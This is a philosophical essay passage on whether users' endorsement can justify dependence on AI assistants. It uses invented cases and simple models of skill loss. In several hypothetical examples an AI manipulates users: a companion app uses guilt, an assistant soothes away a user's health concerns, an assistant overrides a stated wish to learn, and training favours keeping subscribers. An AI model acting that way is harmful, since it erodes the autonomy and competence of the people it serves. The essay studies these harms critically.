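Some writers worry more about lost authenticity than about lost competence. A person can often regain a skill, sometimes just by working without the AI system. Changed values are harder to detect, and a person's new values may make her reluctant to recover her old ones.

For the same reason, Buijsman and colleagues don't object to every loss of skill. If a programmer becomes worse at writing code alone but better at producing it with an assistant, they think this may be unproblematic. They are much more concerned when people lose control over their decisions and values. Part of Marek's work, turning figures into paragraphs, is a lot like writing code. But deciding whether the figures really show that evictions fell is a judgement, and he used to make it while he wrote. Buijsman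 and colleagues offer no rule for tasks that combine the two.

### The tests applied

The verdicts below are judgement calls, and some readers will disagree with a few of them.

| Test | Priya's tutor | Leo's companion | Dana's assistant, asked to teach | Marek's honest assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive, intent, covertness, harm | Passes: it means to change her, but openly and for her good | Fails if Leo doesn't see what the app is doing; unclear if he does | Unclear: she can see the finished report, but not its effect on her wishes | Passes: it hides nothing and has no plan to change him |
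| How the change came about | Passes: she can question it and stop | Fails: guilt makes it hard to step back | Fails: it replaces the change she was working towards | Passes: he chose each step |
| Consent to being changed | Unclear: adults agreed for her | Fails, unless he asked for a companion that behaves this way | Fails: she had said how she wanted to change | Probably passes: he has not objected, but nobody asked him |
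| Standards of the role | Passes | Fails as a friend; nobody has settled the standards for companions | Fails as a teacher | Passes |
| Competence and authenticity | Passes | Probably fails: the guilt distorts what he wants | Fails on competence | Unclear: he has lost a skill but knows that his wishes have changed |

Every test that gives a definite answer on Priya's tutor accepts it, and most of those tests reject Dana's assistant. They reject it for different reasons, so a change to the case could remove some objections and leave others. If Dana had never asked for coaching, the assistant would not have overridden a stated wish or betrayed a teaching role, and the only remaining objection would be her loss of competence. Her original story is less clear-cut than the version tested here, because in the original the assistant did coach her and she was free to ignore the paragraphs it offered.

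### The honest assistant

Marek has almost nothing to complain about, but he is dependent. He can't produce a report on time without the service, and he no longer wants to. Franklin and colleagues cite research showing that people tend to prefer activities that are easier for them, so an assistant can change its users' preferences by being useful, even if nobody plans it.

One could conclude that Marek's case passes the tests, and that it should. Most people with a car would struggle to cover the same distances on foot, and nobody thinks the manufacturers manipulated them. Marek asked for each kind of help and got exactly that. If the arrangement turns out badly, he made a poor choice, as adults are allowed to do. A rule against this sort of change would also forbid most useful tools. As Carroll, Chan and colleagues point out, almost any AI system that interacts with people will influence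 them.

But the tests may also miss losses like Marek's, because they are easiest to apply to a single act and his loss comes from many acts together. He decided to have his figures checked, then to have one section drafted, and so on. Each decision was sensible, and he never decided to give up writing. By the time he might have noticed that he had given it up, going back would have meant weeks of slow, bad drafts. The test about how a change comes about could cover this if it were applied to the whole year, by checking whether Marek could still change his mind at the end with an amount of effort he would accept.

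Whether a person could easily undo a change in their preferences is a useful question, but reversibility can't be a strict requirement. People who have children or move abroad can't easily undo how the experience changed them, and Priya couldn't go back to hating mathematics if she tried. If a change is hard to undo, that is a reason to make sure the person intended it, but it doesn't show that the influence was illegitimate.

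Marek's transcripts also don't show why the assistant behaves as it does. Suppose one company trained its assistant only to give accurate and useful answers, and another trained its assistant to keep people subscribed. If honest, competent help happens to score best by both measures, Marek would have the same conversations with either assistant. His lost wish to write would be a side effect of the first company's training but part of what the second company's training rewarded. Carroll and colleagues say that a training objective has an influence incentive if every policy that scores best on it changes the person's preferences from what they would otherwise have been. This definition can cover both companies, because successful training brings about the change either way. Others count only the second, assuming that side effects are usually less harmful than influence that training directly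 rewards. Carroll and colleagues doubt that this assumption holds in many real settings.

Marek was treated identically in both cases, so he has no more reason to complain about one conversation than the other. But the companies differ in what they are likely to do next. If honest help stops being the best way to keep subscribers, the second company's training will start to favour something else.

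The assistant also never mentioned what a year of delegating might do to Marek, though every figure it gave him was accurate. By Carroll, Chan and colleagues' definition this isn't covert, because covertness requires an attempt to change someone, and there was none. By Ashton and Franklin's proposal, a system that could predict the change should have asked him about it first. How much the omission matters depends on what the developer knew. The evidence that assistants weaken people's wish to work alone comes mostly from short trials, and an assistant that warned every user about speculative effects would be tiresome and possibly wrong. But if the evidence becomes firm, it will be hard to call an assistant fully honest if its developer knows what usually happens to people like Marek and the assistant never mentions it.

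If the assistant had told him and he had carried on anyway, the tests would give little reason to object to the influence. Any remaining objection would have to be about the dependence itself.

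## Whether a person's endorsement can justify dependence

Suppose the assistant does tell Marek that people who hand over their reports for a year usually stop wanting to write them, and asks whether he would like to carry on. He thinks about it over a weekend and says yes. He knows that he depends on the service and is glad to, so anyone who still objects seems to be telling him how to live. But Dana approves of her dependence too, and Alice, whose assistant soothed away her worries about fast food in the example from Carroll and colleagues, is happy with the result. Anyone who thinks approval settles the matter for Marek but not for Dana or Alice has to explain the difference.

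### What it means to approve of a wish

The usual account of endorsement comes from Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). Frankfurt calls a desire to do something a first-order desire, and a desire to have such a desire a second-order desire. He imagines a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving so he can understand them better, but doesn't want the craving to make him take the drug. The doctor has a second-order desire but not what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition, which is a desire for a particular first-order desire to move him to act.

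Frankfurt then compares three addicts, as course notes from Pomona College explain. The unwilling addict wants the drug and wishes he didn't, so his craving moves him against his will. The wanton addict has no opinion about his craving. The willing addict is delighted with his. Frankfurt thinks the willing addict's will is not free, because he would crave the drug whatever he thought about it. But Frankfurt also thinks he takes the drug freely, and is responsible for doing so, because he wants this desire to move him.

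Dana endorses her dependence, which puts her in roughly the position of Frankfurt's willing addict. She would probably ask for the report even if she wished she didn't want it, because the alternative is five hours of bad drafting, but she has no such wish. On Frankfurt's account, her requests are therefore her own, and she is responsible for them. This doesn't show that the arrangement is good for her, since an addict can be happy with his addiction without heroin being good for him.

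Developers have started to use a person's approval as a standard for whether dependence is acceptable. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave, states, "Acceptable forms of reliance are those that a person would endorse on reflection". Its example is someone who asks for code and doesn't want to learn how to write it. It makes exceptions for people who have said that they want to improve their own abilities, and for cases where Claude can reasonably infer that dependence isn't in the person's interest.

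This handles the easy cases well. If Dana asks for a spreadsheet formula, nobody needs to teach her how formulas work. Her reports are harder, because in January she fell under the exception and by September she had dropped the wish that put her there. The standard doesn't specify whether the reflection should happen before or after the assistant has changed her, or how much she should know when she reflects. Four versions of it give different answers:

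| Who approves or disapproves | Dana | Alice | Marek |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person before the change | Disapproves: she wanted to learn | Disapproves: she asked the assistant to refuse her | Unknown: nobody asked him |
| The person after the change | Approves | Approves | Approves |
| An informed person who has kept the skill | Unknown: she never had the skill | Probably disapproves, if the soothing hid risks to her health | Unknown, but he is close to being such a judge |
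| The person after ideal reflection | Unknown | Depends on how she would weigh health against peace of mind | Unknown |

### Asking beforehand

The assistant can't have shaped an opinion that Dana held before she used it. Lecture notes on Frankfurt from MIT OpenCourseWare compare a desire that a hypnotist implants against someone's will with one that someone paid the hypnotist to implant. The two desires may feel identical afterwards, but only the person who paid got what he asked for. Similarly, if Dana had said in January that she never wanted to learn report-writing and wanted the assistant to always do it for her, it would be hard to find fault with her dependence in September.

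Alice foresaw that she would ask for fast food and told the assistant in advance to refuse, which is stronger than stating a preference. Ulysses did the same kind of thing when he had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore his later orders. Jon Elster made him the standard example of such self-binding in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). Alice's later request is what she had predicted, so it isn't by itself a reason to think that she has learned anything. Dana, by contrast, said what she wanted but never asked the assistant to hold her to it.

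Ulysses had heard what the Sirens would do to him, though, and he needed the ropes only until the ship had passed. Alice's instruction has no end date, and her doctor may later tell her that an occasional burger is fine. Other changes are hard to judge in advance. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul describes a person who could become a vampire. All her friends have done it and say it is wonderful, but she can't know what it is like until she has done it, and by then she will care about different things. Dana was in a similar position in January, when she was a novice guessing whether she would enjoy writing.

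Earlier approval can also be mistaken. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot trained to satisfy the preferences its user, Charlie, had at the outset. Charlie endorsed some unhealthy patterns of thought then, so the chatbot encourages them, even if he would have come to question them later. If approval given in advance had final authority, Charlie could not withdraw it after changing his mind.

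### Asking afterwards

By September, Dana has lived with the arrangement, which is a good reason to listen to her. In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the lawyer Cass Sunstein relied on judgements like hers when they proposed steering people towards choices that leave them better off as judged by themselves. Paul and Sunstein (2019) examined the difficulty with this standard in *As Judged By Themselves*. If steering someone also changes what she values, she may be glad afterwards whichever way she went, as Dana would be with either coaching or finished reports.

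Approval is evidence that an arrangement is good for someone only to the extent that she would be less likely to approve of a bad one. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all dependent users are in an arrangement that is good for them, and that 90% of these users approve of it, compared with 30% of those in a bad arrangement. A user who approves then has a 75% chance of being in a good one. Now suppose that the assistant encourages everyone to feel comfortable relying on it, and approval rises to 98% in good arrangements and 80% in bad ones. A user who approves then has only a 55% chance of being in a good arrangement, compared with 50% for dependent users overall.

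Disapproval is still good evidence of a bad arrangement in this example. Without the encouragement, 88% of the users who disapprove are in a bad arrangement, and with it, 91% are. A developer whose assistant makes people comfortable should therefore learn little from hearing that they are happy to depend on it, but a lot from hearing that some of them are not. The calculation assumes that an arrangement can be bad for someone who approves of it. Philosophers who think a person's good is simply getting what she now wants would reject that assumption, but they would then have to say that things went well for Alice even if soothing her ruined her health, as long as she remained content.

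### When the assistant shapes the approval

Frankfurt's critics raised a version of this problem before AI assistants existed. If a desire isn't fully someone's own just because she has it, it is unclear why her desire about that desire should have more authority. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), a manipulated or oppressed person's judgements about herself may be as tainted as her everyday decisions, and reflection is often just rationalisation. A third-order judgement could test the second-order one, but it would need testing too, and so on without end.

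*It's Easy Being Free*, a paper on Frankfurt's account, adds that a person can bring her desires into agreement with her desires about them by changing either one. A smoker who wishes that he didn't smoke could lose the craving, or he could keep it and lose the wish to be rid of it. The paper finds no principled reason to rule out the second way. Something similar happens to Alice, who wants burgers but also wants to be someone who eats well. The assistant ends the conflict by soothing her until she loses her concern for her health.

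An assistant can take part in the reflection directly, because people ask it for advice about themselves. When Dana wonders in May whether she is leaning on the assistant too much, she may well ask it. Askell and colleagues want Claude to help people reflect in ways that they would endorse, including about ethics. That hope is reasonable, but it creates a circularity, because the assistant helps with the reflection that is supposed to justify Dana's reliance on it.

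*Disputing Autonomy* (2008) divides the replies to the regress into structural and procedural ones. Structural replies appeal to something in the person's present state of mind that ends the regress. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, Frankfurt appealed first to decisive commitments and later to satisfaction, meaning the absence of restlessness or resistance to one's motives. Marek is satisfied in this sense after his weekend of thought. But satisfaction is nearly useless as a safeguard against an assistant, because a soothing assistant removes restlessness, and Alice has none left.

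Philosophers such as John Christman and Alfred Mele have developed procedural replies, on which an approval's standing depends on how it came about. The approval counts if the person reflected without distorting influences and her attitudes have a suitable history. This stops the series of approvals, since a history is not another approval that needs testing. But somebody has to decide which influences distort, and that raises the same disputes about what counts as manipulation. Marek's approval passes on most views. Alice's fails if the assistant calmed her by playing down the risks, and Dana's depends on how much one thinks the ready paragraphs distorted her thinking.

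An assistant could shape approval at every level, but it doesn't follow from the regress that this happens often. Getting Dana to want help with this month's report is presumably easier than changing what sort of worker she wants to be, and Ashton and Franklin expect preferences about one's own preferences to be fairly stable. She can also reconsider her approval with a friend, or at the end of a month's holiday. The regress most undermines her approval if the assistant is also her main source of advice about whether to keep using it.

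### Adapting to what is available

Social philosophers met a similar difficulty in people who seem content with very little. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Elster took his title from the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. He called preferences like the fox's adaptive preferences. They form without the person's noticing and relieve the frustration of wanting something out of reach. Elster contrasted them with deliberate attempts to change one's own character, and with learning. To test for learning, he considered someone who moves from the country to the city and comes to prefer it. If her old preference returns once she moves back, she had only got used to the city, but if she still prefers the city, she had probably learned something about the two ways of life.

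Dana could test her September wish by working without the assistant until she became reasonably good at reports, and then choosing again. If she wanted to keep writing them herself, the wish was mostly habit. If she still wanted to hand the work over, she would have a good claim to know what she was giving up.

Martha Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* (2000) describes Jayamma, who spent decades carrying bricks at a kiln in Kerala. She earned less than the men and had no chance of promotion, but accepted this as how things were. Nussbaum concludes that satisfaction can't be the measure of justice, and proposes a list of central capabilities, such as bodily health and practical reason, that everyone should have a real opportunity to exercise. Serene Khader's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) is more cautious, because many people in bad circumstances judge sensibly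 among the options they have. Khader is concerned with preferences that conflict with basic flourishing, and that people formed in conditions unfavourable to it and would probably give up after scrutiny and in better conditions.

Dana and Marek don't come close to meeting these conditions. They have decent jobs, and a person can flourish without writing reports. Nussbaum's and Khader's accounts would give an outsider reason to doubt someone's approval of dependence only if the dependence deprived her of something basic, such as her health or the ability to reason about her own life. This might be true of Alice, or of a user who could no longer make an ordinary decision without asking the assistant.

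Donald Bruckner argues in *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) that many adaptive preferences are rational and worth acting on, and that the person's own endorsement distinguishes these from the rest. A student who gives up on becoming a concert pianist after hearing the competition, and comes to love teaching, has not deceived herself. An advantage of Bruckner's criterion is that no outsider needs a list of what is good for her. The criterion works for the fox because the grapes don't help him form his opinion of them, but Dana's assistant may help her form her opinion of it, in which case the criterion runs into the regress.

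### Weighing one self against another

Instead of choosing between Dana's earlier and later judgements, one could give each some weight. Richard Pettigrew works this out in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), where a person deciding for herself takes a weighted average of what her past, present and future selves value. Take Dana's invented ratings for a single month's report. If those from January (coaching 6, finished report 2) have weight $w$ and those from September (1 and 8) have weight $1-w$, the averages are:

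$$\text{coaching} = 6w + 1(1-w) = 1 + 5w$$

$$\text{finished report} = 2w + 8(1-w) = 8 - 6w$$

Coaching scores higher than the finished report if $w$ is greater than 7/11, or about 0.64. With equal weights, the finished report scores higher, 5 to 3.5. The data don't determine the weights. As with real-time reward, the result also depends on the scale. If September's ratings are halved, coaching scores higher with equal weights, 3.25 to 3.

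Pettigrew suggests that closely connected selves deserve more weight in each other's decisions, and that a past self can have a claim if she made sacrifices that benefit the present self. Both ideas are reasonable. The first applies to January's Dana, who is only eight months away and much like her successor, and the second to Marek's earlier self, who spent ten years becoming good at something. But Pettigrew's method is for a person choosing for herself. If Dana decides to become someone who delegates, she will have to live as that person. An assistant that makes the same choice for her may gain from it, and won't suffer the consequences if it turns out badly.

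### Ideal reflection

A more ambitious approach is to imagine a judge with none of Dana's limitations. Roderick Firth's *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952) describes an observer who knows every non-moral fact, can vividly imagine everyone's experience, and is impartial, calm and consistent. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) applies a related idea to AI, proposing that a very powerful system should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. In his example, someone wants a diamond and picks box A, though the diamond is in box B. In one sense this person wants box B, and a helpful system would hand it over.

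The approach works well for mistakes of this kind. If Dana thinks that the assistant saves her five hours a month and it saves her one, her better-informed judgement is easy to predict and an honest assistant can just ther the correct figure. But most of what is at stake in her case isn't a factual mistake. An ideally capable Dana could write the report in her head, so we can't infer what the actual Dana should do from the ideal Dana's taste for writing. As Peter Railton argued in *Moral Realism* (1986), the useful question is what the better-informed person would want her actual self to want. Even so, Dana might decide to delegate if she began by thinking about her tenants, but return to writing if she began with her pride in her work. Yudkowsky recognised that such a process may not produce a single answer, and treated this as a reason for the system to do less.

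Nobody can ask an ideal Dana the question, so someone has to predict the answer. Carroll and colleagues point out that including states people aspire to but can't reach would add more difficult value judgements to their model. In practice, the assistant or the company behind it would make the prediction. A company that earns money from subscriptions would then estimate how much its customers, at their wisest, would approve of depending on its product.

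### Every preference has causes

Dana could object that all of this singles her out. Her January wish had causes too, perhaps a parent who admired self-reliance or a new employee's eagerness to impress. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002), nobody can govern herself without being subject to influences that she did not authorise. If having such causes discredits an approval, no one's approval counts, including her critic's. She could add that no one has a neutral standpoint from which to correct her, and that it is disrespectful to set aside what she says about her own life.

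The distinction between basic and ideal autonomy supports Dana. Basic autonomy is the status of a responsible person who can speak for herself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that any plausible account must grant it to most adults, because it protects them from paternalism. Ideal autonomy is complete freedom from distorting influences, and perhaps nobody achieves it. A critic who dismisses Dana's approval because it falls short of the ideal treats her as though she lacked basic autonomy. Some philosophers go further and hold that a person who accepts severe constraints isn't autonomous, however freely she accepted them. The usual objection is that this view reserves autonomy for ways of life the philosopher likes, and the same objection applies to the claim that nobody can validly approve of depending on a machine.

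Much of this protest is right, and it rules out any general rule that approval counts for nothing once an assistant has influenced it. Such a rule would also be biased unless it discounted approval of independence in the same way. If a year of the assistant's coaching had made Dana love writing, few people would distrust her enthusiasm, even though the assistant had caused it.

But we can doubt someone's judgement on one matter and still respect her. A doctor can suspect that a patient who says he feels fine is ill, and still not treat him without his agreement. Addicted smokers are autonomous people in general, even if some of them can't control this one habit. We can also compare causes without a neutral standpoint, by asking whether they leave a person able to change her mind when she has reason to. On some accounts, this responsiveness to reasons is what makes someone self-governing.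 Marek would presumably think again if the reports got worse or the price tripled. If Alice's assistant soothes her so well that a bad blood test doesn't trouble her, her approval will last whether or not the assistant deserves it.

Askell and colleagues similarly think that relying on AI for information can be as healthy as relying on a good doctor or an encyclopedia, as long as people's trust responds to whether the source is reliable. The same condition could apply to approval of dependence. It would apply equally to Dana in January, who should have been ready to give up on writing if she turned out to be bad at it.

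### Judges who know both lives

John Stuart Mill proposed in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that the better of two pleasures is the one that almost everyone who knows both prefers. Dana has received finished reports and written bad ones, but she has never written a good one with ease, so she can't make this kind of comparison. Marek can compare ten years of enjoyable writing with a year of delegating, so his approval deserves more weight than hers. The experienced programmers who would not work without AI for METR's study had also worked both with and without it.

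Mill saw that the test could go wrong, because many people who abandon the higher pleasures have already lost the capacity for them, which fades easily without exercise. Marek will remember for years that he enjoyed writing. But whenever he tries it again he will write slowly and clumsily, and he may conclude that he has grown out of it. Without practice he becomes a worse judge of what he gave up. People with experience can also get the facts wrong. In the experiments by Yu and colleagues, using a chatbot made people more inclined to think that it was faster, though it saved them almost no time.

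People who have kept their skills are better placed to judge dependence, but they face a different choice from people who have lost them. Delegating saves Dana far more time now than it would if she had kept practising. A practised Dana might think that saving an hour and a half a month isn't worth losing her skill, while an unpractised Dana thinks it absurd to spend five hours on a report. Neither is mistaken, because the practised Dana is judging whether the dependence was worth entering, and the unpractised Dana is judging whether it is worth leaving now.

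Asking people who have kept the skill would also give a biased answer, because people tend to keep up the skills they enjoy. A fair comparison would randomly assign people either to delegate everything or to keep doing some of the work themselves, then ask both groups after about a year which arrangement they preferred. None of the trials of reliance described earlier did this. If most of those who stayed in practice still chose to delegate, that would be better evidence for Dana's arrangement than anything she can say about it now.

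### What approval can establish

Dana's approval bears more heavily on whether she may carry on than on whether carrying on is good for her. She is deciding about her own work and her own evenings. If she understands the arrangement and could still refuse it, the assistant may normally go on writing her reports, even though it helped to form her opinion. An assistant that refused would be overruling an adult because of its own past influence on her. Askell and colleagues similarly want Claude to respect people's right to decide matters within their own lives. Alice's case is harder because she used the same right to ask the assistant to refuse her. Reminding her of that instruction before ordering the food would show some respect for both of her wishes, though an assistant that gives in as soon as she asks a second time has not really kept its promise.

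How strongly a person's approval of dependence supports the claim that it is good for them varies a good deal. Marek's approval is fairly strong evidence because he has lived with and without the assistant, thought about it away from the assistant, and would reconsider if the service got worse. Dana's is weaker because she knows only one side of the comparison. It would be weaker still if she had reached it in conversation with the assistant, or if the assistant had left her with so little confidence in her own drafts that she no longer seriously considered writing them herself. People also tend to accept what they can't easily undo. If going back would take weeks of bad drafts, a person may approve of the arrangement because that is less painful than regretting it.

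A person's later approval of a change doesn't excuse the way it was made. A surgeon who operates without consent has wronged the patient, even if the patient is delighted with the result. If a company had trained its assistant to make users feel incapable, Dana's later contentment would not excuse the company, although it might be a good reason to let her keep her current arrangement.

Her permission also covers only the effects on herself, such as never writing a good report. She can't accept, on behalf of the tenants whose cases the reports describe, that nobody at the charity will be able to tell when a report is wrong.

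## How dependence that everyone endorses can still leave people less capable

Nobody at the charity has to agree to run an organisation that can't check its own reports. Each person only has to agree to something smaller, such as handing over this month's draft. A long run of such agreements could lead to enfeeblement even if the assistant never lies, flatters or does poor work. The argument has five steps:

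1. The assistant does what its users want now.
2. Using it makes them want to rely on it more.
3. They approve of each increase in reliance when it comes.
4. Their ability to do the work alone falls.
5. Their approval stops showing whether they have lost anything they would care about.

If all five hold, people could endorse every step and still end up less capable than they would have chosen to be.

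Step 1 describes what developers try to build. Trials support step 2 over periods from minutes to a month. In one, people who had just used a chatbot chose it again more often than people who had worked alone. For step 3, Claude's users gave high ratings to conversations that might have distorted their judgement, but nobody asked them about relying on Claude more.

The evidence for step 4 is mixed. Liu and colleagues found lower unaided performance, but they measured it minutes after taking the assistant away. Buijsman and colleagues review research on longer use at work. Auditors who had mainly worked with audit-support software were worse at audit tasks than similarly experienced auditors who had not. Financial professionals reported that as they relied more on decision-support systems, they knew less about their customers and about how to do the work unaided. Both findings concern specialised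 software, and the second depends on people's judgement of their own decline. The review also cites an experiment in which students wrote better peer reviews with AI prompts and worse ones when the prompts stopped. This shows the prompts helped, but not that the students lost an ability they had before.

Step 5 is conjecture, because none of these studies tracked approval and unaided ability in the same people for long enough to see whether approval stays high while ability falls. A small model can at least show how that could happen.

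### Marek's reports in numbers

This example uses invented numbers for Marek, the experienced report-writer at another charity. Each round is one monthly report. To him, a report he writes himself is worth 10 times his skill, after allowing for the time it takes, and one from the assistant is worth 7. His skill starts at its maximum of 1. Each report he hands over multiplies it by 0.8, and each one he writes alone multiplies it by 1.25, up to that maximum.

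At first Marek values a report he writes himself at 10 and one the assistant writes at 7, so he prefers to write his own. Then a colleague falls ill, leaving him no time to write for two months, and he hands both reports to the assistant. His skill has now fallen to 0.64, so a report of his own is worth 6.4 and he prefers the assistant's. The assistant hasn't improved, and Marek's idea of a good report hasn't changed.

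If he wrote the next report himself anyway, he would lose 0.6 that month, and the one after would be worth 8. But he chooses the better option for the current month, and the gap is wider the next month. The table shows how much he would lose by going back to unaided work at different points.

| Reports handed over in a row | Worth of his next own report | Own reports before he beats the assistant | Total loss over those reports | Own reports until he is ahead overall |
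|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.4 | 1 | 0.6 | 2 |
| 4 | 4.1 | 3 | 5.4 | 6 |
| 6 | 2.6 | 5 | 13.5 | 11 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 9 | 35.3 | 22 |

Marek's approval of the assistant grows as his position gets worse. After two handovers he prefers its report to his own by 0.6, and after ten by 5.9. Each time, he is right that the assistant's report is the better one that month. But he is getting 7 a month when he could have been getting 10. This loss never shows up in his monthly comparison, because he compares the assistant's report with the one he could write now.

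The result depends on how fast skill fades, and a fifth per month is surely too fast for someone with ten years' practice. If Marek lost 5% a month, he would have to hand over seven reports in a row before he preferred the assistant's, so a two-month interruption would do no harm. The result also depends on how good the assistant is. If its reports were worth 9, a single handover would be enough to change his preference, and after ten it would take him 65 reports of his own to come out ahead, though he would lose only 1 point a month by staying. A better assistant therefore makes dependence easier to fall into and harder to leave, but reduces what he loses by staying dependent.

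In *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, Huang and Vishnoi (2026) analyse a more general model with a similar result. A person's skill rises with practice and decays when they delegate, and they delegate a larger share of their tasks whenever the AI has been outperforming them. Everyone drifts towards either full skill with no delegation or no skill with full delegation. With the paper's default settings, someone as good as an AI of middling skill (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1) drifts towards losing the skill if they start out delegating more than a third of their tasks. If both have a skill of 0.8, the threshold is a ninth.

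Skill tips into collapse in the model because people adjust how much they delegate in response to recent results. If they always delegated a third of their tasks, regardless of results, their skill would settle at 0.5. Huang and Vishnoi also prove that AI help can raise performance at first but leave it lower in the long run than it would be with no help. They say that the model is meant to show what kinds of path are possible and that they have not fitted it to human data.

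Other models add conditions. In *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026), more AI assistance always lowers the long-run distribution of skill, but this result depends on the assumption that assistance and effort are perfect substitutes. Output also falls, but only if skills decay fast enough and the loss from lower skill outweighs the gain from the AI. In *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026), workers who must step in when an AI system fails get less practice as failures become rarer, so firms have to keep them more involved to preserve their skill. The charity would have the same problem, because people there would get less practice at catching the assistant's mistakes as it became more reliable.

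### A foresighted person might do the same

One could say that Marek simply failed to look ahead. Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, argued that looking ahead doesn't rule out dependence. They call a person potentially addicted to something if consuming more of it now increases how much they will consume later. On this definition people can be addicted to heroin, but also to jogging or religion. Past consumption builds up a stock $S$, which fades at a rate $\delta$:

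$$\frac{dS}{dt} = c(t) - \delta S(t)$$

Here $c(t)$ is current consumption. The stock affects how much a person enjoys the next unit and how much they earn. A rational person knows this and chooses the path of consumption that maximises their total satisfaction over time. Their tastes stay the same while the stock changes. Marek fits this description quite well if the stock is the practice he has missed.

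In this theory, strong addictions have an unstable middle level. People below it drift towards quitting and people above it towards heavy use, so a temporary event can have permanent effects. Becker and Murphy's example is a soldier who starts taking drugs under the stress of fighting in Vietnam. By the time the stress ends, he may have built up so large a stock that continuing is his best plan, although he would never have started without the war.

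Suppose Marek's colleague had been ill for ten months instead of two. Going back to writing would then be worthwhile only if Marek expected to write at least 22 more reports. With perfect foresight, he would stay with the assistant if he planned to retire in a year and a half. If he had no plans to leave, the answer would depend on his patience. Going back would be worthwhile if he valued each month 5% less than the one before, but not if he valued it 6% less. Becker and Murphy expect people who care less about the future, or who have less of it left, to become addicted to harmful things more easily.

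On this view, Marek's approval is sound, and taking the assistant away would hurt him. Becker and Murphy likewise argue that people who became addicted because they were unhappy would be even unhappier without the drug. In their view, an addict who says he wishes he could stop will stop once he finds a way to make the long-term gain exceed the short-term pain, much as single people who want to marry will marry once they find a way. *Is Addiction "Rational"?* explains that, under this theory, governments should consider only the harm that addicts do to other people when deciding how to regulate. Harm to the tenants would then be the only reason to worry about Marek.

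But the theory assumes that people foresee what their consumption will do to them. *Is Addiction "Rational"?* found that earlier evidence for this was very fragile, though its own test showed that smokers cut down after states announced a tax rise but before it took effect. *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking* (Chaloupka, 1990) found that younger and less educated smokers behaved much more short-sightedly than others. People do respond to harms they know about. Becker and Murphy cite an estimate that cigarette consumption per person fell by 34% in the 11 years after the US Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking. Marek has had no such report to respond to, and in the trials of small tasks, users misjudged even how much time a chatbot was saving them. People can't plan for a loss they can't predict, so the theory doesn't show that most people's dependence is rational, only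 that it can be.

### What has Marek lost?

Perhaps nothing has gone wrong if Marek's wants are met. He likes the reports and doesn't miss the writing. People have given up many skills to tools without regret, and an outsider who calls this a loss is judging it by his own taste for self-reliance rather than Marek's. This position is hard to refute when the assistant is better than Marek ever was. If its reports were worth 11, he would be better off every month than he was as a skilled writer, and worse off only when the service failed.

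If the report is worth 7, though, people who hold this position have to explain what it means for wants to be met. Marek gets the best option available to him each month, but he also wanted the 10 he used to get, and he would have written the third report himself if he had understood the consequences. By his own standards alone, he is 3 points a month worse off.

In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue that losing agency, roughly the capacity to foresee the results of one's actions, change the world and choose among future goals, is a harm in itself. They argue that an AI system aligned only with people's intentions will erode this capacity by design, because interacting with the system also shapes those intentions. People may feel in control long after they have lost it, so the feeling doesn't protect them. The authors want AI systems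 to treat preserving agency as a separate objective that satisfaction can't outweigh.

A simulation illustrates this. A simulated person repeatedly chooses among four actions that are equally rewarding in the long run. The value of each action drifts at random, and an AI system recommends one and slightly raises its value. In one version, this nudge is only 1/200 as strong as the random drift. After 10,000 steps, the person gets much more reward than without the AI system, but almost always chooses the same action.

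The simulation makes the worry precise, but the person in it can still take the other three actions and has only stopped choosing them, just as someone who always orders the same dish could still order another. The loss is clearer if the unused options disappear, as Marek's ability to write does. A strict rule against losing options would also forbid much that people value, since taking up one career or marrying one person closes off others. And Mitelut and colleagues want AI systems to judge how agency is affected instead of humans, which fits poorly with the aim of keeping humans in control.

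A commenter on an online summary of *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* objected that people typically want to keep their agency, so a system that learned human values properly would preserve it. The reply was that agency would wear away under pressure from other objectives unless it had special priority, and that human values are too flexible to resist this. The numbers for Marek support part of that reply. Even if he had cared about being able to write in January, an assistant that served only his current choices would have helped him lose the ability.

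Sharma and colleagues apply a test that falls between these two. They consider whether a person needs the lost skill to see the world accurately or to live by her own values. A sailor who has switched from navigating by the stars to using GPS knows her position better than before, and she can still decide where to go and get there. She needed the lost skill only to find her position, which she now does with GPS.

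Putting figures into words is like that for Marek, but judging what the figures show is part of understanding his tenants' situation accurately. A sailor whose GPS is wrong will find out when she reaches the wrong harbour, whereas Marek may never learn that a report's interpretation of the figures was wrong.

Suppose also that Marek can catch the assistant's mistakes only while his skill is above 0.5. After four handovers it has fallen to 0.41, so from the fifth report on he misses them. A report might then be worth 5 while he still rates it 7. Until then, his approval was at least right about the current month, but now it is wrong even about that. Someone who cares only whether Marek's wants are met should therefore object too, because Marek wants accurate reports.

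For one person, the view of Sharma and colleagues seems the most plausible, because it explains why nobody regrets losing star-sighting but many people would worry about Marek's judgement. It has two weaknesses. People may not know which skills their judgement depends on until they have lost them. The definition also covers only what happens to a person, not what they would be able to do, so it leaves out the risk that the GPS will fail. One sailor can reasonably take that risk because others could help her, but if every sailor takes it, nobody will be able to help.

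### A whole population

When many people rely on assistants, each person's choice changes what the others face. Suppose most charities have assistants write their reports and funders shorten their deadlines to match, so that an unaided report by a fully skilled writer is now worth 6 instead of 10. No charity then gains by going back to writing its own reports, however skilled its writers are. Every charity would prefer the old deadlines and its own reports at 10, but none can bring these back alone, so each can truthfully say that relying on the assistant is the right choice.

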